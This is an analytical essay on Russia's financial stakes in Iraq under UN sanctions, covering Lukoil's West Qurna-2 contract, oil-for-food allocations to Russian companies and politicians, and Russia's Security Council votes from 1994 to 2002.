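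Jamestown Foundation's *Differences Remain Following Iraqi-Russian Talks* reports that Russia's energy minister, Viktor Kaluzhny, told the Iraqis in the autumn of 1999 that Russian firms lacked the funds to start work on the field and that Western creditors would not lend to them while the sanctions lasted. The sanctions therefore held the project back by deterring lenders, even where they did not forbid the work. Kaluzhny's answer also suggests that a narrow UN exemption would not have been enough for work to begin.

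Lukoil's defence was strong on the main development work, which the contract put off until the sanctions ended. It was weaker on the preparations, which the contract called for straight away, because surveys and cost estimates were lawful. Al Bawaba reported in December 2002 that the consortium had taken no steps towards carrying out the deal, and al-Najm said two months later that Lukoil had invested no money in the previous three years. The contract allowed Lukoil to take its case to arbitration in Geneva.

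### What the contract was worth

News reports gave figures for the contract ranging from $3.5 billion to $80 billion. The lowest is the amount the companies would have to invest, the highest are estimates of the oil's value or of Iraq's income from it, and none of the figures is the companies' profit.

| Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | Cost of developing the field | Knott |
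| About $4 billion | Worth of the agreement, apparently the same cost | Washington Institute |
| $60–70 billion | Value of 5.1 billion barrels of oil over 23 years | The Moscow Times |
| About $70 billion | Iraq's total revenue over 23 years, according to its oil minister | Knott |
| More than $80 billion | Iraq's possible earnings over 23 years | Jamestown Foundation |
| At least $20 billion | What Lukoil threatened in 2003 to claim from any rival that took the field | Watkins |

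The estimate in The Moscow Times' *Moscow's Softening Stance on Saddam* came from Gennady Krasovsky, an analyst at a Moscow brokerage. It implies an oil price of about $12 to $14 a barrel and includes production costs and everything that would go to the Iraqi state.

The CIA's *Senior Executive Intelligence Brief* (2002) states that the consortium would "receive at least 4 billion barrels". That would be about four-fifths of the field's planned output, which is hard to reconcile with the $70 billion that Iraq expected to earn. The figure probably counts oil that the consortium would pump, most of which would have belonged to Iraq.

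#### An estimate of the profit

At full output of 600,000 barrels a day, the field would produce 219 million barrels a year. If the Russian partners made a profit of $1 to $2 on each barrel, they would earn $219 million to $438 million a year. Lukoil, with 52.5 of their 75 percentage points, would get 70 per cent of that, or $153 million to $307 million.

The assumed $1 to $2 a barrel can be compared with the service contract Lukoil signed after winning the field again in 2009. Lukoil gets 75 per cent of a fee of $1.15 a barrel, or about 86 cents before tax, on top of its costs. The Moscow Times' *LUKoil consortium closes Iraq oil deal* describes production-sharing contracts as more lucrative than such fixed fees, so a dollar or more seems reasonable for the 1997 terms.

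The Iraqi minister's $70 billion forecast gives another rough check, if it meant what Iraq would keep after paying the companies. Knott reported that Iraq sold oil to Jordan at $15.25 a barrel in 1996 and $19.10 in 1997. At the lower price, the contract's 5 billion barrels would bring in about $77 billion, leaving the companies $1.35 a barrel. The $3.5 billion investment would use up about 70 cents of that, before the cost of running the wells. At the higher price, the companies would have $5.20 a barrel for costs and profit. Their profit therefore depended heavily on the price of oil and could have exceeded $2 a barrel.

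Most of the profit was also a long way off. The consortium expected to reach stable output only in the seventh year of operations. As a simplification, assume that it earns nothing for six years and then makes its full profit in each of the remaining seventeen. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the contract is worth $1 billion to $2 billion on the day work begins. The value today then depends on when the sanctions end:

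- If they end in two years, the contract is worth $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion.
- If they end in seven years, it is worth $0.5 billion to $1 billion.

Lifting the sanctions five years sooner would therefore have been worth about $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion to the Russian companies. With the same dates and rate, the gain on the debt would have been $0.9 billion after the Paris Club's 65 per cent cut. On these assumptions, the contract gave Russia somewhat less reason than the debt to want the sanctions lifted early, even though its headline value was far larger.

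The estimate assumes that the companies recover their investment without delay, and a long wait for cost oil would reduce the profit. It also leaves out the chance of a high oil price, an extension or faster production, all of which could have made the contract much more valuable. It does not count the gains to Russian suppliers and the Russian treasury, or the standing Lukoil would have gained among international oil companies from a giant foreign field.

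### A right that depended on two conditions

The West Qurna-2 contract would gain value for the companies only if the sanctions ended while the government that had granted it, or another that honoured its contracts, was in power. Juhasz similarly writes in *Key oil auction in Iraq today* that all the foreign oil contracts of the period would have taken effect if the sanctions had ended with Saddam still in power.

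Leaving aside the cost of delay, the right is worth *p* × *q* × *V*, where *p* is the probability that the sanctions end in time, *q* is the probability that the government then in power honours the contract, and *V* is the contract's value once work can begin.

If *V* is $1.5 billion, and there is an even chance that the sanctions end and an even chance that the government then in power honours the contract, the right is worth $375 million. If an invasion makes the end of the sanctions certain but cuts the chance that Iraq honours the contract to one in five, the value falls to $300 million. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a holder of such a contract cares how sanctions end as well as when. Lukoil stood to gain most if the Security Council declared Iraq disarmed and left its government in place.

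Ending the ban on Iraqi oil exports would have been enough for Iraq's creditors, but Lukoil also had to bring in rigs, pipe and pumps. It therefore needed the Security Council to lift the ban on sales to Iraq as well, or the 661 Committee to approve the equipment item by item.

Lukoil could try to protect itself against a change of government by seeking assurances from potential successors, but this risked its standing with the existing government. According to Energy Intelligence, Baghdad cancelled the contract after learning that the company had been manoeuvring to keep its position in Iraq if Saddam fell.

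## How Iraq used contracts and oil sales to press Moscow

Iraq could cancel Lukoil's contract with a letter, and it gave up little by doing so while the sanctions lasted, since no company could develop the field anyway. The Russian side stood to lose much more, so Moscow had a reason to stay on good terms with Baghdad. The Soviet-era debt gave Iraq less leverage, because Iraq had no payments to stop and the Security Council had already confirmed that it owed the money.

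Such a threat works only if Moscow believes that its response will affect what Iraq does. Suppose the stake is worth *S* to the Russian side, and Iraq will withdraw it with probability *a* if Moscow refuses a request and with probability *b* if Moscow agrees. Agreeing is worth (*a* − *b*) × *S*. With a stake of $375 million, the value in the earlier example for West Qurna-2, and invented probabilities of 60 and 10 per cent, Moscow should be willing to make a concession that costs it up to $188 million. If Moscow thinks that Iraq is bluffing, or that Iraq will cancel whatever Russia does, it should concede nothing. A contract that has already been cancelled also gives Iraq no leverage, unless Iraq can credibly offer to restore it.

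### The warnings of 1999

In the autumn of 1999 Iraqi leaders complained that Russia supported them only with "declarations", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Iraq Seeking to Win Friends and Influence People in Moscow*. Iraqi oil officials warned that Russian companies could lose their contracts if they did not start work soon, even under sanctions. This demanded more of Russia than a vote in the Security Council, because it meant breaking an embargo that Russia was legally bound to enforce.

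Viktor Kaluzhny, the Russian energy minister, signed new contracts on a visit to Baghdad. In early October he told reporters that the Russian authorities might now overlook it if oil companies began to carry out their contracts in Iraq. Later that month an Iraqi newspaper quoted the country's oil minister as saying that Russian companies had started on contracts worth about $400 million. Russian diplomats quickly denied this.

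Kaluzhny conceded little with his hint. Russian firms lacked the money to begin work, as he had told the Iraqis, so he was offering to tolerate something that was unlikely to happen. If Lukoil invested nothing, as Iraq later complained, the warnings did not start any drilling at West Qurna-2.

Iraq tried again in December, when the Council was about to vote on a British-Dutch draft that created a new inspection body and offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated. When France moved towards supporting the draft, Baghdad warned that French oil companies would lose all their contracts. France then abstained, apparently because of the threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *…But Russia Suggests It Is Still Too Tough* (1999). Tariq Aziz was in Moscow at the time, and Jamestown assumed that he was delivering the same message there. He wanted Russia to veto the draft, but it abstained.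 Russian officials said this was because the draft's conditions for suspending the sanctions were vague, which they feared would let Washington and London block any relief. That objection was reasonable on its merits, so the abstention is weak evidence that the threat worked.

Moscow may also have used its position on Iraq to bargain with Washington. In November 1999, American officials apparently leaked a proposal that Igor Ivanov had made to the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he had hinted that Russia could be more flexible on Iraq if the United States kept the war in Chechnya off the Security Council's agenda. Russian officials denied this. If the leak was accurate, Baghdad was competing for Russia's support with the United States, which could offer something Moscow wanted more.

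### The $40 billion package of August 2002

Iraq made its largest promise on 16 August 2002, when it announced contracts worth $40 billion over five years for Russian firms to modernise its oil, electricity, chemical, farming and transport sectors. The United States was then preparing to overthrow Saddam, and some Russian officials were hinting that Moscow might not object too strongly if its economic interests were safe. In *Russia and the War in Iraq*, a briefing for the US Congress, Goldman (2003) suggests that Baghdad may have been trying to secure Russia's political support.

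The sum was implausibly large, because Iraq was promising Russia more than the $34.5 billion of civilian goods it bought from 3,614 companies worldwide over the whole life of the oil-for-food programme. Iraq could have paid for the package only if the sanctions ended or the UN released far more money than before.

The package was also not yet binding. In mid-December the CIA wrote that the two countries "may sign early next year" a long-term agreement covering more than 60 projects. Iraq gave up nothing by offering an unsigned agreement and could easily have withdrawn it. The pending deal also gave Moscow a reason to want Saddam to stay in power, since a successor could decline to sign.

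### Why Iraq cancelled the Lukoil contract

Four months after promising Russia $40 billion, Iraq cancelled the largest contract a Russian company already held. A deputy oil minister wrote to Vagit Alekperov that the West Qurna-2 deal had ended on 9 December 2002. Lukoil's spokesman asked how "a petty bureaucrat" could cancel a law that Iraq's parliament had passed, according to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN.

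Iraq's ambassador in Moscow, Abbas Khalaf, gave reporters the official explanation that the Lukoil consortium had not met its obligations. The oil minister, Amer Rashid, said that Iraq was free to cancel when a company failed to meet its obligations "over a long time". Rashid's acting successor repeated the charge in February 2003, citing the $200 million that Lukoil should have invested, Dawn reported.

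The charge was probably true in substance, since Lukoil never claimed to have spent such a sum in Iraq, although the sanctions excused much of the delay. But it does not explain the timing, because Iraq had known about the missing investment since at least 1999 and had only complained about it. Alekperov told Reuters there could be no economic reason, because the situation was no different from six months or three years earlier.

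More recently, Alekperov had reportedly discussed Lukoil's future in Iraq with the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, and with Iraqi opposition leaders. Goldman writes that many analysts saw the cancellation as retaliation. According to Al Bawaba's *Lukoil’s loss of Iraqi oilfield contract final* (2003), Iraqi officials also accused Lukoil of trying to guarantee its rights to the field in case of an American-led war.

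Alekperov gave a different political explanation, which did not mention his own talks. He thought Baghdad was reacting to Russia's support for the return of weapons inspectors, which the Council had approved in November. Russian experts quoted in Dawn's *Iraq cancels contract with Russian oil firms* also saw the decision as pressure on Moscow. The CIA considered it a possible tactical move before the Council discussed Iraq's weapons declaration. It noted that Iraq could retract a deputy minister's letter more easily than one from a higher official, and thought Baghdad might quietly hint at reinstating the deal if Russia took a helpful position.

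Retaliation against Lukoil fits the evidence best, because Iraq treated the company and the country differently. In December it had demanded that another Russian firm replace Lukoil, and in February it said that the field was still open to other companies, "above all from Russia". A government that mainly wanted to punish Moscow for its vote is unlikely to have favored Russian companies. Iraq may also have wanted to put pressure on Moscow, since it could punish Lukoil while letting the company's Russian rivals and the Russian government hope to benefit from the field.

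The decision also hurt Iraq. CACI Analyst (2002) reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry said it did not correspond to the two countries' friendly relations and pointed out that Moscow was working hard for a peaceful solution. An unnamed Russian government source told the media that Iraq had removed one of the main reasons for Russia to oppose military action. The CIA read this as a counterthreat. Whether or not the source meant it as one, the reasoning was sound, because Russia had less to lose from Saddam's fall after the cancellation.

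In January 2003 there were reports that Lukoil had won the field back. MEES's *Lukoil Fails To Secure West Qurna-2 Concession* (2003) contradicted them, and on 10 February the acting oil minister declared the matter closed.

### How Iraq distributed its oil

Russian companies also earned money from trade with Iraq while the sanctions were still in force. They contracted for about $19.3 billion of Iraqi oil under the oil-for-food programme, roughly 30 per cent of all sales and more than the companies of any other country. These figures come from the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the last report of the Volcker inquiry. The largest Russian buyers were Zarubezhneft, with more than 168 million barrels, the trading firm Alfa Eco, with 106 million, and Mashinoimport, with 87 million.

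When the programme began, Iraq's oil minister was anxious to sell to anyone who would send a tanker, whatever their nationality, and the first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt. Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan told the inquiry that Iraq had sold to American companies in the hope of softening Washington's attitude, and that it gave their oil to Russian companies when this failed. From mid-1998 Iraq refused direct allocations to American, British and Japanese firms and gave preference to firms from Russia, France and China, the permanent members of the Security Council that favoured lifting the sanctions.

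Baghdad could use oil allocations to reward or punish every six months. Before each phase of the programme, officials of SOMO, the state oil marketer, revised the previous list of buyers. A committee of senior ministers under Ramadan then adjusted the list on political grounds, and Saddam approved the result. Ramadan handled Russia and China, while Aziz handled France and Italy. Iraq could increase or cut an allocation by a few million barrels at a time, which made it more flexible than an oilfield contract that Iraq could cancel only once.

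Russia's government helped decide which of its companies benefited. The inquiry obtained a list of proposed allocations dated 25 May 1999, with the Russian energy ministry's seal and Kaluzhny's signature. When the oil company Tatneft asked Baghdad for more oil that March, Iraq's deputy oil minister refused because the Russian ministry had not assigned the company any. Russian officials admitted that the ministry nominated companies but denied that it distributed allocations among them. They called the list an internal procedure that had nothing to do with the sanctions.

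When the inquiry published its report, Volcker said that Saddam had favoured those he felt, "rightly or wrongly", would help to end the sanctions (RFE/RL, 2005). *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, similarly judged that Saddam's primary goal from 1991 to 2003 was to get the sanctions lifted while keeping the regime secure, and that he wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his banned weapons afterwards. By its account, the oil-for-food programme rescued Iraq's economy and gave Saddam the means to undermine the sanctions, and by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping them in practice.

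Iraq sometimes put revenue ahead of political favour. In the autumn of 2000 it began to demand an illegal surcharge of 10 cents a barrel. At the end of the year it tried to raise this to 50 cents, but customers refused to pay and it settled for 25 to 30. Many regular customers still dropped out, and buyers from Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Italy and Malaysia replaced French and Chinese ones, but many Russian contracts continued. Between March 2001 and December 2002, Iraq's embassy in Moscow collected more than $52 million in cash surcharges from 23 companies, 20 of them registered in Russia. Its records show $7.9 million for Zarubezhneft and $1.1 million for Lukoil. The inquiry warned that a surcharge on a company's contract did not prove that the company itself had paid it or knew of it.

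The $19.3 billion was the price of the oil, and the Russian side's profit was far smaller. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005), holders of allocations typically charged 3 to 30 cents a barrel for passing them on. At an assumed average price of $19 a barrel, Russian companies bought about a billion barrels over six years, on which such commissions would have totaled $30 million to $300 million. Much of the oil then went to American and other foreign traders. Even a few cents a barrel, however, could bring a party or an individual a large income.

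### Allocations to Russian politicians

Iraq set aside "special" allocations for people and organisations it considered friends. They did not have to know anything about the oil trade, because an intermediary could sign the contract and sell the cargo on. The inquiry found Iraqi records of the following allocations:

| Name in Iraqi records | Barrels allocated | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party of the Russian Federation | 125.1 million | Its leader, Gennady Zyuganov, did not respond to the inquiry |
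| Vladimir Zhirinovsky, leader of the Liberal Democratic Party | 73 million | Publicly denied receiving "a single cent" |
| Party of Peace and Unity | 55.5 million | Its leader, Sazhi Umalatova, said she had asked for oil but received none |
| Alexander Voloshin, the Russian president's chief of staff | 4.3 million | Said the letter in his name was a forgery |

The case against Zhirinovsky is the strongest of the four because part of the evidence comes from bank and property records. Between May and September 1999 Bayoil, an American trading company that financed cargoes from his allocations, sent about $1.68 million to a Liberian company linked to a Bayoil employee. Within days of each transfer, the Liberian company sent a similar sum to an account in Cyprus "in favor of Igor Lebedev", the name of Zhirinovsky's son. In March 2002 Zhirinovsky wrote to Aziz offering a building in central Moscow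 to settle what he owed. A Russian certificate records the transfer of a building from Lebedev to the Republic of Iraq.

The evidence about the other party leaders is mostly correspondence. Zyuganov wrote to Aziz in February 1999 to question a 50 per cent cut in the oil going to a foundation through which the Communists received part of their allocation. Umalatova confirmed her signature on a March 2000 letter asking SOMO to move her party's oil from Lukoil to another company, which contradicts her claim that she had no dealings with the buyers. Her party never held a seat in parliament, so Iraq did not always give oil allocations to people with much influence.

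Voloshin mattered most, but the evidence on him is much weaker. In May 2005 the Senate subcommittee traced nine allocations between 1999 and 2003 to what Iraqi officials called the Russian Presidential Council, which Voloshin headed. His friend Sergey Issakov had travelled to Iraq and handled many of the contracts. Aziz told the subcommittee that Iraq gave Issakov oil to buy influence. In October the Independent Inquiry Committee reported that the signature on a letter requesting oil in Voloshin's name was not substantially similar to his known signatures. It also found nothing connecting him with Impexoil, the company that bought the oil. Iraqi officials evidently believed they were rewarding the Kremlin, but somebody may have used Voloshin's name without his consent.

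The subcommittee also looked for links between oil and Russia's conduct in the Council. Ramadan described the allocations as "compensation for support", but the subcommittee called it "problematic" to match an allocation to a particular vote. It found one case that former Iraqi officials described as such compensation. In the summer of 2000 Russia threatened to veto an American proposal against smuggling across Iraq's borders, and Saddam told his subordinates to "show gratitude" with more oil and more contracts for goods. In July 2001, after Russia had resisted the smart-sanctions plan, Iraq awarded three Russian companies 30 million barrels in two days. Because both rewards came after Russia had acted, they do not show that it acted to get the oil, though they may have encouraged Moscow to expect more.

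Three inquiries reached similar conclusions about Iraq's motives, but they relied heavily on the same witnesses. All three interviewed Aziz and Ramadan, who were then prisoners. The Iraq Survey Group cautioned that detainees feared prosecution and tended to shift blame, though Ramadan talked about corruption in the programme after his interrogators showed him a captured document. SOMO's tables and the bank records are better evidence of who received oil than the interviews are of why they received it.

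Most of the Russians named rejected the findings. RFE/RL (2005) reported that Sergey Lavrov, by then foreign minister, said some of the documents the inquiry had shown Moscow were fake, particularly the officials' signatures. The doubts about Voloshin's letter support Lavrov's claim, but Russian officials did not dispute the list Kaluzhny had signed. Lukoil said it had followed Russian law and the UN's conditions and that the report contained no evidence against it. A deputy leader of Zhirinovsky's party called the accusations nonsense and American revenge on those who had supported Iraq.

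### Stakes in lifting the sanctions and stakes in keeping them

Unlike the debt and the oilfield, the profits from oil allocations depended on the sanctions staying in place. Baghdad could choose its customers for political reasons because the proceeds went into a UN account that it could not spend freely. Without sanctions, it would have received the money directly and had good reason to sell to the highest bidder. It would also have had less need to buy support in the Council.

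| Russian stake | Main holders | If the sanctions stay | If they end and Saddam stays | If Saddam falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-era debt | Russian treasury | Iraq pays nothing | Iraq can begin to pay | New rulers may refuse to pay |
| West Qurna-2 contract | Lukoil and its partners | The field stays idle | Work can begin | New rulers may reject the contract |
| Privileged trade | Oil traders, exporters and political recipients | Profits continue | Much of the privilege disappears | The privilege ends |

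British intelligence drew the same distinction shortly before the war. On 3 September 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, completed a paper called *Iraqi Trade: A Tool of Influence*. The Iraq Inquiry quotes it in *Development of UK strategy and options, late July to 14 September 2002*. The committee judged that the status quo gave Russia "a privileged commercial position", while a government that replaced Saddam might not honour contracts that could not start until sanctions ended. It estimated that Russia would earn $2.5 billion from oil-for-food contracts in 2002 and that Iraq owed Russia at least $8 billion in old debt.

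On the earlier assumptions, ending the sanctions after two years instead of seven was worth about $0.9 billion to Russia on the debt and $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion on the oilfield. If a tenth of the $2.5 billion was profit, Russian firms were making $250 million a year from the programme. Losing that for the five years in between would have cost them about $0.8 billion at the same 10 per cent discount rate. The profit rate is a guess, and some of the trade would have survived the end of sanctions. Still, the lost profits could have offset a good part of Russia's gain from lifting the sanctions.

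The gains and losses would have fallen largely on different people. The treasury would collect the debt, and Lukoil hoped to pump the oil, but traders and politicians earned the commissions. But Zarubezhneft and Mashinoimport, Lukoil's partners at West Qurna-2, were also among the largest buyers of Iraqi oil, and Lukoil bought some as well. At 3 to 30 cents a barrel, Zarubezhneft's commissions would have totaled $5 million to $50 million, which it could collect without waiting for the Security Council.

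Moscow's official complaints were about its losses from the sanctions. In an August 2000 letter to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Igor Ivanov put them at more than $22.7 billion and added that Iraq could not repay a debt of over $7.8 billion. But Russian diplomats also defended the traders' interests. On 16 August 2002, the day Iraq announced the $40 billion package, the Foreign Ministry called for a special meeting of the 661 Committee. The ministry wanted to stop the United States and Britain from setting the price of Iraqi oil only after it was sold. That practice left less room for surcharges and commissions, but ending it would not have helped with Lukoil's field or the debt.

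The British committee thought that Russia had more leverage than Iraq. That seems right, because Iraq had few other friends with a veto, while the $2.5 billion that Russia expected from the programme was about a tenth of what its own oil exports had earned in 2000. The committee also expected that Iraq would be unable to increase oil production by much, which would have made it hard to offer Russia more.

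The committee also reported that Iraq had pressed Russia to trade illegally and that the Russian government "had resisted". This is consistent with the idle oilfield and with Iraq's smuggling, which went mainly through its neighbours. *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker* (Volcker, 2005) attributes more than $10 billion of Iraq's roughly $12.8 billion in illicit income to oil sold to Jordan, Turkey and Syria outside the programme. The surcharges are harder to reconcile with Russian resistance, since Iraqi records show payments on the contracts of Zarubezhneft, a state company. Moscow seems to have refused to break the embargo openly while doing little to stop Russian companies from making illegal payments within a legal programme.

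According to the same assessment, Iraqi bribes had helped to create "an influential pro-Iraqi lobby in Russia". Two of its members, Zyuganov and Zhirinovsky, publicly demanded an end to the sanctions, although this would probably have ended their oil allocations too. As long as the United States could use its reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place, they could make this demand without risking their oil.

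## Russia's votes and proposals on the sanctions, 1994–2002

Russia vetoed no resolution on Iraq between 1994 and 2002, though it threatened to more than once. Wagner noted in *UN Security Council Not Likely To Agree on Iraqi Sanctions* (summer 2001) that no permanent member had yet vetoed a resolution on Iraq. None did in the following eighteen months. Russia's only veto in these years, in December 1994, concerned Bosnia.

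A threatened veto can still decide the outcome, because a draft's sponsors would often rather rewrite or shelve it than lose a vote. The reverse veto worked the same way when Russia proposed steps towards ending the sanctions. The United States and Britain stopped the drafts before a vote, so neither had to cast a veto. The table therefore includes drafts the Council never voted on.

| Date | Text | Russia's vote | What Russia sought | Effect on the sanctions |
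|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1994 | Resolution 949, on Iraqi troops near Kuwait | For | A diplomatic end to the crisis | None |
| 21 June 1997 | Resolution 1115 | For | No immediate new penalties | Suspended two sanctions reviews and threatened penalties |
| 23 October 1997 | Resolution 1134 | Abstained | Credit for Iraq's progress on disarmament | Put off reviews until April 1998 and threatened a travel ban |
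| 12 November 1997 | Resolution 1137 | For | No authority to use force | Imposed the travel ban on certain officials |
| April and July 1998 | Russian drafts on nuclear weapons | No vote | A finding that Iraq had met its nuclear obligations | None |
| 17 December 1999 | Resolution 1284 | Abstained | Clear terms for suspending and lifting the sanctions | Removed the ceiling on oil sales and offered a suspension |
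| June 2001 | British draft on smart sanctions | No vote | A text that led to the lifting of the sanctions | None |
| 3 July 2001 | Resolution 1360 | For | The old programme without the British changes | Extended oil-for-food by 150 days |
| 29 November 2001 | Resolution 1382 | For | More time, and a promise to clarify Resolution 1284 | Extended oil-for-food by 180 days and set a date for a new goods list |
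| 14 May 2002 | Resolution 1409 | For | Freer civilian trade under an agreed list | Let most civilian imports through without committee approval |
| 8 November 2002 | Resolution 1441 | For | Inspections, with no automatic authority for war | None directly |

### The border with Kuwait and a six-month timetable

When Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, flew to Baghdad. He met Saddam on 13 October, and the two sides issued a communiqué. Hamdoon and Sidorov (1994) sent it to the Security Council for Iraq and Russia in *Letter Dated 14 October 1994*. Iraq announced that its troops had withdrawn the night before and said it was ready to settle the question of Kuwait's sovereignty and borders "in a positive manner".

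In return, Russia offered a timetable. Once Iraq had recognised Kuwait, Russia would support the formal start of long-term weapons monitoring and a trial of the system lasting up to six months. According to the communiqué, the Council would then decide on paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, which covered ending the oil ban, "without imposing further conditions", although Russia had no power to commit the Council to this.

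Kozyrev presented the plan to the Council on 17 October, two days after Russia had voted for a resolution demanding that Iraq pull back. His speech was more cautious than the communiqué suggested. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *3439th Meeting* (1994), he said that monitoring could begin in about a month and that a decision on the oil embargo could follow about six months later, if Iraq cooperated honestly. He also said that the Council had to be ready to take "Yes" for an answer. On his schedule, the ban could have ended around May 1995.

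He also argued that the Council, unlike a criminal court setting the length of a sentence, often imposed sanctions without saying clearly when they would end. He wanted it to adopt a procedure for lifting sanctions at the same time as the sanctions themselves. But he did not think states could leave a sanctions regime on their own, since only the Council could repeal its decisions.

Iraq recognised Kuwait and its border on 10 November. The UN Security Council issued a statement acknowledging the recognition documents, which included a decision signed by Saddam. The Moscow Times' *Iraq Recognizes Kuwait at Russian Behest* reported that the White House wanted recognition in "practice as well as in words" and had further demands, including the release of political prisoners. Britain's ambassador said that Iraq had removed one impediment but that others remained. In Moscow, Ivan Rybkin, the speaker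 of the lower house of parliament, welcomed a step towards lifting the sanctions because it would help Iraq repay its debts to Russia, money he called "very necessary for us now".

The Council never took the decision that Kozyrev had scheduled. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons, and it disclosed much more after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August. These admissions supported Ekeus's doubts and badly weakened the claim that Iraq had met paragraph 22.

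### Two votes on the inspectors in 1997

Russia again argued for lifting the sanctions in the spring of 1997, soon after Lukoil signed its contract. Primakov, who had succeeded Kozyrev, met Tariq Aziz on 9 May. Afterwards the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Iraq was cooperating on disarmament and that the UN should therefore consider removing the sanctions faster, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Lines Up With Baghdad on UN Sanctions* (1997).

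A month later Iraq barred UNSCOM's inspectors from several sites. The United States and Britain proposed new sanctions in response, but Russia, France and China opposed them. Bill Clinton then appealed to Boris Yeltsin at the Denver summit, where Russia was also settling the terms of its entry into the Paris Club. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian-U.S. Compromise on Sanctions Against Iraq* reports that Primakov and Madeleine Albright agreed on a text on the morning of 21 June. Under it, the United States would wait four months before seeking new sanctions, and Russia accepted in principle that the Council might impose them.

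The Council met that night, with Lavrov in the chair, and unanimously adopted Resolution 1115. The resolution stated a "firm intention" to penalise the Iraqi officials responsible unless UNSCOM reported that Iraq was substantially complying. It also suspended the periodic sanctions reviews until October. The suspension had very little effect on Iraq. In the UN Security Council's *3792nd Meeting* (1997), the American representative explained that it covered only two reviews, on 30 June and 30 August, and that neither could have changed the sanctions.

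Russia and its allies had obtained larger changes to the text. Egypt's ambassador said the first draft had contained additional sanctions and would have given some of the Council's powers to UNSCOM, a technical body. China noted that the sponsors had also deleted a reference to a wider pattern of Iraqi non-cooperation. Lavrov said the agreement was meant to finish disarmament quickly and did not rest on "the logic of punishment". Primakov nevertheless had to deny at a press conference that Russia had sold out Baghdad to keep the summit harmonious.

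The four months ended in October, when Richard Butler, who had replaced Ekeus as head of UNSCOM, could not report substantial compliance. Nine members sponsored a resolution threatening to bar the responsible Iraqi officials from travelling abroad if Iraq had not given inspectors unrestricted access by April 1998 (United Nations, 1997). The Council adopted it as Resolution 1134 on 23 October by ten votes to none, with Russia, France, China, Egypt and Kenya abstaining.

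Lavrov gave three main reasons for abstaining, recorded in the UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997):

- The sponsors had refused to mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's report, which noted significant progress on nuclear weapons. In Russia's view this part of the Iraqi file "can be viewed as closed".
- The draft changed the wording on access for inspectors, although Resolution 1115 and its test of "substantial compliance" remained in force. Iraq would therefore face two different standards.
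- Under a paragraph added the day before, the Council would begin listing officials for the travel ban, although it had not yet decided to impose one. Lavrov called this faulty in both logic and law.

He conceded that questions remained about biological weapons and that Iraq had fallen short in its dealings with inspectors, but he described the recent incidents as isolated. Bill Richardson, the American ambassador, mocked this argument. Some members had pointed out that Iraq had blocked only six of 670 inspections, and Richardson said that by that logic a man who entered a bank 670 times and robbed it six times would be a substantially law-abiding citizen. The ratio was also weaker evidence than Iraq's defenders claimed, because a government hiding something would need to block only the few inspections that came near it.

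Lavrov's legal objection to the list was stronger, but Russia did not think the faults serious enough for a veto. The resolution passed with ten votes, one more than it needed.

### Primakov's bargain with Aziz

Six days after this divided vote, Iraq ordered the American members of UNSCOM to leave. It is uncertain whether the abstentions encouraged this decision, but the expulsion lost Iraq much of the sympathy it had gained. On 12 November the Council imposed the travel ban in Resolution 1137, and Russia voted for it. During this crisis, Lavrov accepted "concrete measures" on condition that they did not authorize force.

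The United States was threatening air strikes when Aziz arrived in Moscow on 18 November for talks with Yeltsin and Primakov. The next day he agreed that UNSCOM could resume work. In return, according to the joint communiqué quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Russia would, on the basis of Iraq's compliance, "actively contribute" towards "a quick lifting of the sanctions", and especially towards carrying out paragraph 22 "to the letter and without additional conditions". Russia had made almost the same promise in October 1994.

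Primakov took the plan to Geneva, where he met the American, British and French foreign ministers and a Chinese representative in the early hours of 20 November. Iraq then let the whole inspection team return, including the Americans.

The Los Angeles Times' *Intervention Marks Milestone for Russian Leadership* reported that Russian officials insisted they had made no promises or concessions to Iraq. Richardson likewise told reporters, according to the news agency IPS, that there had been "no deals, no carrots, no winks". He could say this truthfully because only Russia had signed the communiqué with Iraq. The Russian denial is harder to accept, since the communiqué did contain a promise, though it depended on Iraq's compliance and committed Russia only to try, not to succeed.

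Russia acted on it at once. Deputy foreign minister Viktor Posuvalyuk said that Iraq should see "light, not fire, at the end of the tunnel". In a telephone call with Clinton after the Geneva meeting, Yeltsin proposed that the two of them agree on which issues Iraq had settled and then "lift some part of the embargo", according to a transcript at the Clinton Library.

The Council agreed only to review how the inspectors worked. On 3 December it endorsed recommendations from an emergency session of UNSCOM to make inspections faster and more effective (United Nations, 1997). It also acknowledged UNSCOM's conclusion that inspectors should respect Iraq's legitimate security, sovereignty and dignity while applying their mandate in full. None of this eased the sanctions, though faster inspections might have brought a favourable decision on paragraph 22 closer.

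### Closing the weapons files one by one

In 1998 Russia turned Yeltsin's suggestion into a series of proposals. It wanted the Council to close the file on each type of weapon as soon as inspectors had accounted for it, and to ease the sanctions gradually as the files were closed. The United States refused to discuss relief until Iraq had given up all four types: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and long-range missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Russian Differences Over Iraq Run Deep* contrasted the two positions in February 1998 and predicted that the nuclear and missile files would be ready to close first.

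The Russian approach gave Iraq more reason to settle the questions about each weapon than a rule that withheld any reward until inspectors were satisfied on all of them. But closing a file could make it harder to pursue evidence that turned up later. UN officials told the newspaper that inspectors had documented a 1995 sale of missile gyroscopes to Iraq by Russian companies with close ties to their government. Inspectors could have missed such purchases if they had closed the missile file because equipment had been destroyed.

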